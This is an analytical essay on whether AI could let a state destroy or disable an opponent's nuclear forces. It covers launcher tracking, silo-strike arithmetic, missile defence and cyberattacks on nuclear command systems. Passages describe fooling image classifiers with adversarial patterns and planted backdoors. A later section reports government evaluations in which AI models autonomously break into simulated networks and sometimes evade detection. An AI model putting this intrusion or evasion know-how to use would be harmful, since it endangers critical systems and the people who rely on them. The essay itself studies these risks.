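Radar satellites have since become far cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5–10 million each, but Fetter and Sankaran estimate that each one surveys only about a hundredth as much ground as a satellite in the 2007 study. Matching 88 of the large satellites would therefore take about 8,800 small ones, costing $44–88 billion before launch costs. That would save at most half the money, ignoring inflation. The bigger gain from having more satellites would be much shorter gaps in coverage.

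The most detailed model of such a system is MacDonald's *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT doctoral thesis. MacDonald simulated how often different satellite constellations would detect a launcher, modelled the hunter's uncertainty about where it was, and worked out how an attacker could cover its possible locations with warheads. He tested this against forces based on those of a peer and of a weaker country. He found that tracking required at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, and that countermeasures that were cheap or already available could defeat it. Falling satellite prices weaken his point about cost but don't make the countermeasures less effective.

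In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, a later paper presented at Stanford, MacDonald (2023) argued that other scholars had implicitly assumed crews would operate their launchers badly. He concluded that simple changes in how crews operate were enough to keep the launchers safe. A research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021) gives the likely reason: regular gaps of tens of minutes in satellite coverage would repeatedly let a launcher move tens of kilometres unseen. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so crews can know when to drive. If a constellation left no gaps, crews would have to rely on cover and deception instead.

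In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that an American space radar could persistently follow the launchers of China's DF-31 missile. He still thought their survival was not guaranteed, because the American arsenal was so large and having more warheads partly makes up for poor tracking.

The defender could also attack the satellites. According to Fetter and Sankaran, Russian and Chinese analysts have described plans to disrupt American tracking of mobile targets this way. A few large satellites would make good targets, but it would be hard to destroy thousands of small ones faster than the other side could replace them. Jamming the satellites' radar over a small area seems more practical. But a jammer reveals that something nearby is worth hiding, so the defender would want to jam many empty places too.

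### Picking out the right truck

No team of analysts could look through the images from thousands of satellites quickly enough, so this kind of surveillance depends on AI. *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, a 2021 Australian defence paper, says machine learning is better and much faster than people at finding objects in a cluttered background.

Even a very accurate system would raise many false alarms because launchers are so rare. Fetter and Sankaran note that if there were a million other vehicles for each launcher, a program that mistook only 0.01% of them for launchers would produce about 100 false targets for every real one.

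A launcher is much easier to find again after it has been identified once. If a satellite saw it five minutes ago, the program only has to check vehicles within 5 km. If that area contains 200 vehicles, an error rate of 0.01% would give a false alarm in only about one of every 50 searches. Frequent satellite passes and good image recognition therefore make each other more effective, and this combination is the best reason to think that AI could threaten mobile launchers.

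But the hunter has to keep finding the launcher, 288 times a day if there is a pass every five minutes. If it succeeds 99% of the time, it has only about a 6% chance of getting through the day without losing the launcher. At 99.9%, the chance is 75%. Each time it loses a launcher, it may have to search through a million vehicles again, and it has to keep track of every launcher in the force this way.

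### Tunnels, decoys and disguises

Satellites cannot see inside tunnels. An attacker can watch the exits, but it needs to know where they all are, and identical trucks can leave by several at once. The attacker might try to collapse the entrances, since their locations are fixed, but the crew may drive the launcher out before the warheads arrive. Netting is cheaper than tunnels and can hide a truck's shape from a camera, and some nets also scatter radar.

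Decoys increase the number of warheads an attacker needs. Nine convincing decoys for each launcher would mean ten times as many targets, so an attacker that needed a dozen warheads per launcher would need 120.

A country can also disguise its launchers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile that would have travelled in what looked like an ordinary articulated lorry, weighing about as much as a loaded commercial one. Fetter and Sankaran say that even with the sharpest satellite images, no one could have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads.

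Bracken's mix of sensors would partly solve this problem. A decoy that looks real on camera may give off the wrong heat, and a real launcher's crew still has to communicate with its commanders. But the crew can use landlines or very short transmissions, and Fetter and Sankaran think generative AI could produce decoy radio traffic that is hard to distinguish from real traffic. They estimate that a country could fairly cheaply deploy hundreds of fake transmitters for every real one.

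### Fooling the image classifier

Changes too slight for a person to notice can make an image-recognition program misidentify what is in a picture. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. They can often make one without access to the program by building a substitute that does the same job and finding a picture that fools it, because the same picture will often fool the original.

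Developers have tried to protect their programs, but in 2020 researchers defeated 13 recently proposed defences. Fetter and Sankaran add that nobody has found an attack that always works either. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026), a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article on threats to AI analysis of satellite images, cites research on patterned patches that act as camouflage against aerial detection. It also cites research on backdoors, which are flaws that someone plants during training to make the program err when a particular signal is present.

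An image-recognition program is harder to fool with a real truck than with a digital image, because the crew can't control every pixel and a pattern that works from one angle may not work from another. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that China's army is nevertheless teaching troops to deceive AI by changing how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and by feeding bad data into an opponent's systems.

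An image classifier can also fail without anyone trying to fool it. The US Air Force trained an experimental targeting program on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. The program was right about 25% of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90%. Press reports of the test date from 2021, and image recognition has improved a lot since then, so the 25% figure is not a good guide to current systems. The overconfidence is more worrying, because a president would have to rely on the program's estimate of its own accuracy.

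Testing against the real target would help, but the other side can prevent it. A country may keep its best countermeasures out of peacetime exercises, so an attacker would first encounter them in war. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019), a commentary first published by War on the Rocks, suggests also adding signs of fakery to genuine radio traffic, so that an opponent trying to identify fakes would learn the wrong signs. During the 1991 Gulf War, the American Patriot defence system needed eleven software changes before it worked against Iraqi missiles that broke up in flight, and an attacker would not have time for such changes during a nuclear first strike.

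RAND returned to the question in January 2026 with *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), which treats hiding versus finding as one of the four competitions. Among other things, it recommends that the American military look for ways to use AI for deception. The report is about warfare in general, but this advice probably applies more strongly to nuclear launchers, because an army in a conventional war can tolerate missing some of its targets.

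### Striking before they leave

An attacker may not need to track mobile launchers if it can strike them while they are still at their bases. Bracken says no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles. Launchers kept at base during a crisis are exposed because the rival knows where the bases are. Dispersing them makes them harder to destroy, but it also makes war look more likely.

AI is well suited to watching a base because it doesn't have to search a large area and can compare each new image with years of older ones. Fetter and Sankaran worry that a country able to spot mobile launchers preparing to leave their base might use the brief opportunity to attack if it thought war was coming anyway. The US military has sponsored research into using machine learning to spot signs of launch preparations in satellite images, including North Korea's.

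This matters most for countries that keep their forces at low readiness. China would first have to put warheads on most of its missiles, which would give an observer more to notice. Keeping more launchers on the road in peacetime would reduce the danger, but it would wear out the trucks and expose the warheads to accidents and theft.

Small countries have a harder time hiding mobile launchers. North Korea has less territory to hide them in than Russia or China, and aircraft outside its borders could watch part of that territory. Fetter and Sankaran point out that Russia or China might help North Korea deceive American systems. Even so, if AI makes some nuclear forces vulnerable, small truck-mounted forces seem likely to be among the first.

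### What it takes to destroy a silo

The outcome of an attack on a silo depends on how close the warhead lands, how far its blast can reach and still destroy the silo, and whether the missile works at all. Engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable (*CEP*), the radius of the circle within which half of the warheads land. If the lethal radius (*LR*) is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo, the chance that a working warhead succeeds is roughly

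*P* = 1 − 0.5^((*LR*/*CEP*)²).

A warhead whose *CEP* equals its lethal radius has a 50% chance of destroying its target. Halving the *CEP* raises that to 94%. Without better accuracy, the warhead would have to be eight times as powerful to achieve the same result, because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the explosive power.

This is why better accuracy made such a difference. Lieber and Press's brief for the Belfer Center gives a warhead from an American submarine about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance in 2017. If accuracy alone accounted for the increase, a fivefold reduction in *CEP* would have been enough. If two warheads were fired at each of 200 silos, about 166 silos would survive at the 1985 rate and about two at the 2017 rate.

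Reliability is harder to fix. If a missile works 80% of the time and its warhead then has a 90% chance of destroying the silo, the overall chance is 72%. Two such warheads, on separate missiles, destroy the silo unless both fail:

1 − 0.28² ≈ 92%.

Such an attack on America's 400 missile silos would leave about 31 intact. If both warheads aimed at a silo travel on the same missile, one breakdown stops both, and about 83 silos survive. The warheads also have to arrive at slightly different times, and the second has to get through the debris from the first explosion.

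Three warheads per silo would leave about nine silos intact. Four would leave two or three, but would take 1,600 warheads, most of what Russia has deployed. The victim might also launch its missiles before the warheads landed. Silos are therefore quite vulnerable to an attacker with enough accurate warheads, although destroying every one is still difficult.

### The dispute over accuracy

Lieber and Press (2016) argue in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* that accuracy also removes one reason not to attack, because an attacker could now destroy nuclear forces with almost no fallout and far fewer deaths than Cold War planners expected. A nuclear explosion close to the ground draws up soil, which comes down as radioactive fallout. A warhead that explodes high enough to keep its fireball clear of the ground produces very little local fallout, but it has less effect on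 a buried target and so has to be accurate.

Some critics replied that conventional weapons had become accurate enough to destroy hardened targets. Lieber and Press answered that a conventional bomb has to hit such a target directly, and that jamming or bad weather can easily push it off course. The most powerful conventional bomb they cite explodes with the force of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, against about 300 tons for the weakest American nuclear weapon. By the cube-root rule, the nuclear weapon's blast has the same effect at least four times as far away. That allows for some error in aim, but the blast would still not reach a mobile launcher that had driven away half an hour earlier.

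A low-fallout attack would spare many people in the target country and its neighbours, but it would not protect the attacker from the missiles that survived. The lower fallout could still make a strike on a small arsenal more tempting to a leader who thought retaliation unlikely.

Lieber and Press's critics have a stronger case on mobile launchers than on silos. MacDonald's work suggests that pessimists about the launchers' survival have overestimated satellites, and Fetter and Sankaran conclude that a capable and determined country can offset the new threats to its forces. Lieber and Press themselves concede that many countries could make their arsenals much safer with enough time and motivation. Secret intelligence could strengthen or weaken the critics' case, since neither side of the public debate knows how well the American military can already track launchers.

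AI had little to do with the improvement in accuracy. The policy brief attributes the rise from 9% to 90% to better missile guidance and better ways for submarines to determine their position, and mentions AI only in a list of other technologies that add to the effect. In the mid-1980s, the American Pershing II missile already had a warhead that could steer as it fell, which made it accurate enough to use a smaller explosive. AI might still improve reliability by helping engineers find faults in missiles before they fail. In the 400-silo example, raising reliability from 80% to 90% would cut the number of surviving silos from about 31 to about 14.

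## Could AI make missile defence strong enough to stop retaliation?

An attacker that can't count on destroying every submarine and mobile launcher could try to shoot down the missiles that the surviving ones fire. Pimpale thinks missile defence is what makes an AI-enabled first strike viable. AI could help interceptors hit more often and might make them much cheaper. It would help most by telling warheads apart from decoys, but it would also have the least reliable data for that task.

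### From launch to impact

A land-based missile takes a little under 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, Lalwani said on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Its engines burn for the first three to five minutes, called the boost phase. The warheads then coast through space for 20 minutes or more in the midcourse phase. In the terminal phase, which lasts less than a minute, they fall through the atmosphere onto their targets. An interceptor that strikes in this last phase can protect only a small area around its base.

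The United States has one system for defending its mainland against intercontinental missiles, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, which has 44 interceptors. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study led by the physicists Frederick Lamb, Laura Grego and James Wells, describes how it works. Satellites and radars detect the launch within about a minute. When its engines stop, the missile releases its warhead and any decoys, and long-range radars begin tracking them all. The system then launches interceptors from Alaska or California.

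Each interceptor releases a kill vehicle, a device 1.4 metres long that destroys a warhead by colliding with it. Radars send the kill vehicle an estimate of which object is the warhead. The kill vehicle also has a heat sensor, but it detects the objects only about a minute before impact, as points of light, and can't make out their shapes until the last few seconds.

AI could speed up most steps in missile defence. Predicting the path of a coasting warhead is ordinary physics, so better software would improve it little. AI could help more against warheads that manoeuvre, and in deciding which interceptor to send after which object when many are in flight.

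### Eleven hits in twenty tests

Between 1999 and early 2025 the American interceptors hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests, and the tests were easier than a real attack would be. According to the American Physical Society, only two of the tests used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile. Every successful test took place when the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. When testers included decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to tell them apart by the difference.

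The Pentagon's testing office is more positive and says the full system can stop a small number of missiles that carry simple countermeasures. The physicists don't expect it to do much better than that within 15 years. They studied only North Korean attacks of one or ten missiles, and a Russian or Chinese attack would be harder to stop.

Operators would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead. If each interceptor had a 55% chance of hitting and the misses were independent, four would stop a warhead about 96% of the time:

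1 − 0.45⁴ ≈ 96%.

If four interceptors were fired at each warhead, 44 interceptors could engage 11 warheads. The chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63%, even if the attacker used no decoys and the interceptors hit as often as they have in tests under favourable conditions.

A defence could save interceptors by firing one, checking the result and firing again only after a miss. With up to four shots, this gives the same 96% chance of a hit as firing four at once, but uses an average of only 1.7 interceptors per warhead. Software that quickly determined whether each shot had hit could more than double the number of warheads that the same stock could engage. But the United States has never tested its system this way, and the sensors may not be able to tell whether a kill vehicle hit a warhead or a piece of the rocket. Extra shots also don't help if the interceptors share a design flaw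 or home in on the same decoy.

### Telling warheads from balloons

Space has no air to slow a light object, so a balloon of metal-coated plastic follows the same path as a heavy warhead. Suppose a missile releases one warhead and nine balloons. A defence that couldn't tell them apart and fired four interceptors at each would use 40, almost the entire American stock, against a single missile. If AI could pick out the warhead every time, the defence would need only four interceptors.

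Winter-Levy thinks machine learning might help tell warheads from decoy balloons by combining data from many sensors. The two can differ in temperature, in how they reflect radar and in how they tumble.

A program would need to learn those differences from examples, which the other side has good reason to hide or falsify. Winter-Levy points out that a country that knows others are watching its missile tests can stage them to mislead an AI system trained on the results. It can also put the warhead inside a balloon, so that knowing what a bare warhead looks like would not help. The American Physical Society says engineers might be able to test such balloons adequately in ground facilities, where nobody else would see them. The defender could train AI on decoys it built itself, but it would be guessing what the real ones look like.

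An imperfect program would still save many interceptors. Suppose 100 warheads arrive with 900 balloons, and the program correctly identifies 99% of the warheads but misclassifies 10% of the balloons as warheads. The defence would fire at 189 objects instead of 1,000, so at four interceptors per object it would need 756 interceptors instead of 4,000. But one warhead would get through even if every interceptor hit its target, because the program would have classified it as a balloon.

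An attacker can also blind the sensors. A one-megaton explosion 400 km up would create a cloud of electrically charged gas more than 400 km across, and some of the radars that track warheads couldn't detect objects in or behind it. The explosion might also hide the warheads from the kill vehicles' heat sensors.

### How many would get through

If 100 warheads survive a first strike and the defence stops 90% of them, ten get through. The physicists estimate that a single warhead over a large American city could kill a million people. Even if the defence had a 99% chance of stopping each warhead, it would have only about a 37% chance of stopping all 100.

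The best recent evidence from combat comes from shorter-range missiles. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel after giving advance warning. About half failed on their own. The American Physical Society estimates that Israeli and American defences intercepted 60 to 80% of the rest, and the damage was slight. If the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the same interception rate would have meant catastrophe. Intercontinental warheads also travel more than twice as fast.

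### The cost-exchange ratio

A defender can try to make up for poor interceptors by buying more of them, but the attacker can respond by buying more missiles. The cost-exchange ratio compares what each side has to spend. Pimpale gives the example of a $1 million missile. If stopping it takes a $10 million interceptor, the defender spends $10 for each dollar the attacker spends and will lose the race. If the interceptor costs $100,000, the defender spends only 10 cents per dollar and wins.

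These are illustrative figures, and they assume one interceptor per missile. Allowing for misses and decoys, the ratio is

*R* = *n* × *k* × *c* / *m*,

where *c* is the price of an interceptor, *m* is the price of a missile, *k* is the number of objects the defence has to engage for each missile, and *n* is the number of interceptors it fires at each object. The defence wins the spending race if *R* is below 1. With Pimpale's $100,000 interceptor and four shots at a lone warhead, *R* is 0.4, so the defence still wins. If the missile also releases nine convincing balloons, *R* rises to 4, and the interceptor would have to cost less than $25,000 for the defence to win. Cheap interceptors therefore don't remove the need to recognise decoys.

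Current American interceptors cost about $70 million each. The Pentagon expects 31 of the next model to cost about $18 billion, including development and lifetime costs, or more than half a billion dollars each. Real intercontinental missiles also cost far more than $1 million, so the true ratio is less lopsided than these prices suggest. If AI greatly reduced the cost of building military hardware, as Pimpale expects, the leading country could buy far more interceptors, but its rival would only need cheap balloons to keep up.

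### Golden Dome and interceptors in orbit

Hitting a missile while its engines are still burning avoids the problem of decoys, because the missile hasn't released them yet. But to reach the missile in time, a ground-based interceptor usually has to start within about 500 km of the point of impact, which puts most launch sites deep inside Russia or China out of reach. Interceptors in orbit can pass directly over those sites but can't stay there, so most of a constellation is out of range at any moment.

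The American Physical Society calculates that stopping one North Korean solid-fuel missile this way would take at least 1,600 orbiting interceptors, and stopping ten launched together would take about 16,000. Stopping slower-burning liquid-fuel missiles would take only a quarter as many. These figures assume that the interceptors fire almost automatically, because there is less than a minute to decide. AI could help identify the launch that quickly, but if it was wrong, it might send interceptors over China or Russia in peacetime.

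Orbiting interceptors are also the most expensive part of the missile shield that President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025, now called Golden Dome. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a shield matching his order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The office based its estimate on a plausible design of its own because the Pentagon hasn't published one. According to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, which quotes the report at length, the design includes 7,800 orbiting interceptors at $22 million each. They could engage only ten missiles at once, and each would last about five years. Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system with the forces they have now.

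General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Pushes Back on CBO’s Trillion-Dollar Golden Dome Estimate*, he says of the Congressional Budget Office, "They're not estimating what we're building." He may well be right, because the plan has become more modest. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* reports that the first stage is meant to deter a limited attack by a "rogue" state or a surprise strike on America's leaders. A second stage, due in 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

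Guetlein has said he won't pursue orbiting interceptors unless they are affordable, though he hopes AI and new manufacturing methods will lower the price. The Space Force has awarded 12 companies contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to develop them. Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon has since dropped several companies from parts of the competition, including SpaceX from the part covering software to coordinate the satellites. Senate appropriators offered $9.4 billion for Golden Dome in fiscal 2027 against a request for $17.5 billion, according to *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations* from the Cato Institute, which opposes the programme.

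Pimpale imagines a much larger constellation of about 100,000 orbiting interceptors. It could engage about 130 missiles launched together from one region at the budget office's ratio of 780 interceptors per missile, or about 60 at the physicists' ratio for solid-fuel missiles. Replacing the interceptors every five years at $22 million each would cost $440 billion a year. If AI cut the price tenfold, that would fall to $44 billion, which the United States or China could afford. Even this constellation might not stop a full Russian attack, but it would be more useful after most of Russia's missiles had been destroyed on the ground.

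### Why a small shield looks worse after a first strike

Suppose a country's missile defences can stop 50 warheads. If its rival fires 500, 450 get through and the defences make little difference. But if the country first destroys 90% of the rival's warheads on the ground, only 50 remain, and defences that worked perfectly could stop them all. A rival that is confident its all-out attack would get through can therefore still fear that the defences would block its retaliation after a first strike.

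A first strike also changes the cost-exchange ratio. If only one missile in ten survives, the rival has to spend $10 million on ten $1 million missiles to have one left to fire. Pimpale's $10 million interceptor, which costs ten times as much as a single missile, then matches the rival's spending, leaving out the cost of the first strike.

A country may also have trouble firing its surviving missiles together if the attack has damaged its command system. Strategists call this a ragged retaliation. It would especially help orbiting interceptors, since fresh ones could come into range between launches. In War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, Lamb and Grego list ragged retaliation among the smaller attacks that some experts want to defend against. They doubt that the United States could stop even those, because each surviving missile would still carry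 its decoys. Fifty warheads with nine decoy balloons each would present the defence with 500 objects.

China can't safely assume that Lamb and Grego are right. The American Physical Society warned that plans to put more interceptors on ships would give the United States far more interceptors than China would be likely to have missiles left after a first strike. The Navy designed those interceptors for shorter-range missiles, although one hit an intercontinental-range target in a 2020 test under favourable conditions. New weapons take a decade or more to build, so Chinese planners have to allow for how good American defences might become. Missile defences can therefore start an arms race long before they are close enough to perfect to protect cities decisively.

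The first stage of Golden Dome might be meant to protect American leaders from a surprise attack, which would make it easier for them to order retaliation and so strengthen deterrence. But interceptors that can protect Washington from a first strike can also protect it from retaliation, and a rival cannot tell which use the United States intends.

### Ways around a shield

The simplest response to stronger missile defence is to build more warheads and decoys. A country can also use glide vehicles, which are harder to intercept because they manoeuvre. Russia has announced a new heavy missile with room for many warheads and decoys, and in 2021 China tested a glide vehicle that travelled partly in orbit. Either country could also fire at the American system's radars first, since the system depends on a small number of them.

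Other weapons avoid ballistic missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that can carry a nuclear weapon thousands of miles, and a nuclear-powered cruise missile called Burevestnik. A country could also fire short-range missiles from ships near an enemy's coast. Winter-Levy adds that a country could smuggle small nuclear devices into enemy territory, much as Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia to attack its airfields. A slow weapon can still deter if it survives, because retaliation doesn't have to arrive within half an hour.

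These alternatives have weaknesses. An underwater drone can threaten ports and coastal cities but not inland ones. A government would have to plant smuggled devices before a war, in places where it couldn't guard them properly, and their discovery could cause the crisis it feared. An attacker with a large lead in AI might also find ways to stop these weapons, though it would need separate defences underwater, near the ground and at its borders.

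Timing may matter more than any of these weaknesses. Pimpale estimates that a country with a big enough AI lead could prepare a disarming strike in two to five years, much less than the decade a major new weapon usually takes. A rival that waited until the shield was being built would probably have to rely on extra decoys and warheads for its existing missiles. Russia has a head start because it began developing its alternatives years ago.

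## Could AI-enabled cyberattacks disable nuclear command and control?

Weapons that survive a first strike deter an attack only if a government can still order their use. An attacker could try to break into NC3, the sensors, command posts and communications that connect a country's leaders to its nuclear forces. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to weaken these systems, though the hardest to assess. AI models became much better at breaking into computer networks during 2026, which probably makes it easier to spy on a nuclear command system or disrupt part of one. Shutting down a whole system for long enough to prevent retaliation is much harder, and no public test has attempted anything close to it.

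### From warning to launch order

The American system is the best documented. Lalwani says it has more than 150 component systems, while the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250.

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars pick up the missile later in its flight. The United States checks that both agree, because they work on different physical principles and a fault in one is then less likely to be mistaken for an attack. The president then confers with advisers and sends any order through ground stations, hardened satellites and aircraft. The E-4B, a modified Boeing 747, can serve as a flying command centre if an attack destroys the ones on the ground. The E-6B, a modified Boeing 707, relays orders to submarines, and its crew can also launch land-based missiles.

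A launch order only has to get through by one route. If there are *n* independent routes and the attacker has a probability *p* of blocking each, the chance of blocking them all is

*P* = *p*^*n*.

An attacker with an independent 50% chance of blocking each of six routes would have about a 1.6% chance of blocking them all. Even with a 90% chance against each, the attacker would block all six only about half the time.

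But routes that share software aren't independent. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the attacker finds a single flaw that blocks all six. The chance of cutting off the order then rises from 1.6% to about 11%, and a seventh route with the same flaw would barely reduce it. Winter-Levy expects states to guard against this by running their networks on different frequencies and software, and by keeping some equipment that isn't digital.

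### Old equipment and new software

The United States is replacing much of this equipment, at an estimated cost of $154 billion from 2025 to 2034, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Age has offered some protection. The homeland security news site HSToday reports that American officials told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that current nuclear weapons are so old that they contain little information technology at risk. Weapons entering the stockpile after 2030 may contain more. The officials were talking about warheads, but the same reasoning applies to radios and command posts.

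The Pentagon also wants to use commercial systems in NC3. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) says that these raise new problems for regulation and reliability standards. The report summarises a February 2026 discussion of the risks of bringing AI into NC3 as the United States modernises it. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), a study for the British government, covers non-nuclear command systems, where armed forces already depend on civilian satellites, cloud services and undersea cables that they don't control. It found that more connections give an attacker more ways in.

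Another disadvantage of commercial parts is that an attacker can buy the same product and look for flaws in it at leisure, which it can't do with a radio that only one air force owns.

Modernisation can also make the system harder to shut down. The Space Force plans to spread missile warning across many satellites in lower orbits, so that losing a few matters less. This helps a great deal against missiles fired at satellites, but much less against a software flaw that every satellite shares.

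### What the audits have found

Outsiders know very little about how secure NC3 is. American law requires an annual assessment of whether NC3 can withstand cyberattack, and in 2021 Congress ordered an independent review of the safety and security of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the warning system. In January 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general opened an audit of how well the department has reduced cyber risks to its "high-risk" NC3 systems. The *Project Announcement* (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2026) contains no findings.

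The public findings mostly concern the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that looks after the warheads. The Government Accountability Office found that the agency had fully adopted only four of six basic cybersecurity practices in its ordinary computer systems, including those used for weapons design (FedScoop, *Watchdog report identifies cybersecurity failings at National Nuclear Security Administration*). This weakens the assumption that nuclear organisations must have basic cybersecurity under control because the stakes are so high, though it doesn't show that anyone could block a launch order.

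### What an intruder could do

An intruder could try to blind the warning system so that leaders don't learn of an attack until warheads land. This would mainly endanger silo missiles and parked bombers, which may need to launch or take off before then to survive. The intruder would have to disable or deceive both the satellites and the radars, and operators would be alerted if all their screens went blank at once. Removing the missiles from the data while leaving everything else looking normal would work better but require far more knowledge of the system.

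Forging information is riskier for the attacker. A false report that all is well might keep the victim's forces at their bases, but a false report of an attack could cause the launch that the attacker wants to prevent. A false attack report would therefore be more useful to a third party hoping to start a war between two others.

An intruder could also read the data to learn where the victim's forces are. Winter-Levy suggests that AI might help a country hack the systems its rival uses to track and communicate with submarines. The country could then avoid most of the difficulty of searching the sea, unless the rival's navy lets captains choose their own course within a large patrol area and so doesn't know exactly where they are. Mobile launchers seem more exposed to this kind of spying, because somebody has to arrange their fuel, guards and hiding places. The victim is also less likely to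 notice spying than sabotage, because spying doesn't have to interrupt anything.

Finally, an intruder could delay orders. A delay is dangerous when the attacker can use the extra time to destroy the victim's weapons. Otherwise, the victim can still use them to retaliate later.

In the earlier example of America's 400 silos, two warheads per silo left about 31 intact, and it took 1,600 warheads to reduce that to two or three. An attacker who expects the surviving missiles to launch immediately has to fire all 1,600 in one wave. But if a cyberattack delayed the launch order for another hour, the attacker could find the surviving silos and fire two more warheads at each, getting the same result with about 860 warheads. This assumes that the attacker could identify those silos through the dust and smoke, and that it had also prevented the aircraft that can launch the missiles from sending the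 order.

Submarines are much better protected because searching for them is slow. If one sweep of the search area takes 63 days, as Stefanick calculated, a one-day delay would give the hunters only about a 1.6% chance of finding a particular SSBN, and a week would give them about 10%. Delay would hurt China more, because its forces probably need both time and working communications to put warheads on their missiles.

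### What AI models can do to a network

The best public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated company networks and has AI models attack them. One of these networks, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed on Cooling Tower, a simulation that includes industrial control equipment, because it got stuck in the office part of the network.

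A newer version of the same model then completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these results and also estimates the rate of progress on a separate set of shorter tasks. AISI measured progress by the length of task a model could complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would take. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which would nearly triple it in a year. By February 2026, the estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, which would increase the length almost sixfold in a year.

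Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The margin is unknown because the models almost always succeeded on the longest tasks in the set, which take an expert at most 12 hours. AISI had also limited how much text each model could process per task. Without that limit, the models succeeded so often that the researchers couldn't calculate a figure.

A harder test followed in December 2026. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated research company with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the research department's computers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 23 runs they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both Astra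 models devised new methods when familiar ones failed, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier simulations.

For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test the model on real products. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. It solved 39% of the challenges rated hard and none of those rated elite.

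In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating it had never given a model before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Irregular found that the model did not succeed in attacking fully hardened targets. The two statements are compatible if "well-protected" means something like a well-secured corporate network, but a nuclear command system should be closer to the fully hardened targets.

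### What the tests leave out

Nuclear command networks may have no connection to the internet, and none of AISI's tests required a model to get into such an isolated network from outside. In two of the tests, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the attacker starts inside the network. AISI meant a third, Zero Energy, to be harder, but a configuration error gave the models more internal access than intended, though they still had no passwords.

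Bespoke equipment is another gap. The models have presumably learned a lot from public material about common software, but much less such material exists for military radios. Irregular's tests used real hardware, but only hardware that anyone can buy.

The absence of human defenders probably matters most. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, and AISI's earlier simulations did not penalize models for setting off alarms. Irregular did test whether models could evade detection, the only area without real improvement. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the Zero Energy result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

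Zero Energy runs entirely on the company's own machines, with no cloud services. Few businesses today work this way, which limits the test, but it also makes the test more relevant to NC3 because a closed military network may well look more like this than like a typical office network.

These gaps also may not last. The claim that AI had beaten only a small, weakly defended network was fair in April but out of date by December. AISI calls its latest findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. But the new skill AISI observed was forming a hypothesis, trying it on the target and learning from the result. An attacker could do this freely on a copy of a commercial product, while every experiment on a live nuclear command system would risk detection.

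### Getting in and staying in

An attacker planning a first strike needs its cyberattack to work at a particular moment. The traditional approach is to break in early and wait. If defenders have a 5% chance of discovering an intruder each month, the intruder has about a 29% chance of staying hidden for two years. If it needs to stay hidden in six separate systems, and discovery in one doesn't affect the others, its chance of remaining in all six for that long is less than one in a thousand. In reality, finding one intruder would make the defenders search the other systems. An ordinary software update could also remove the attacker's access, even if no one had noticed the intrusion.

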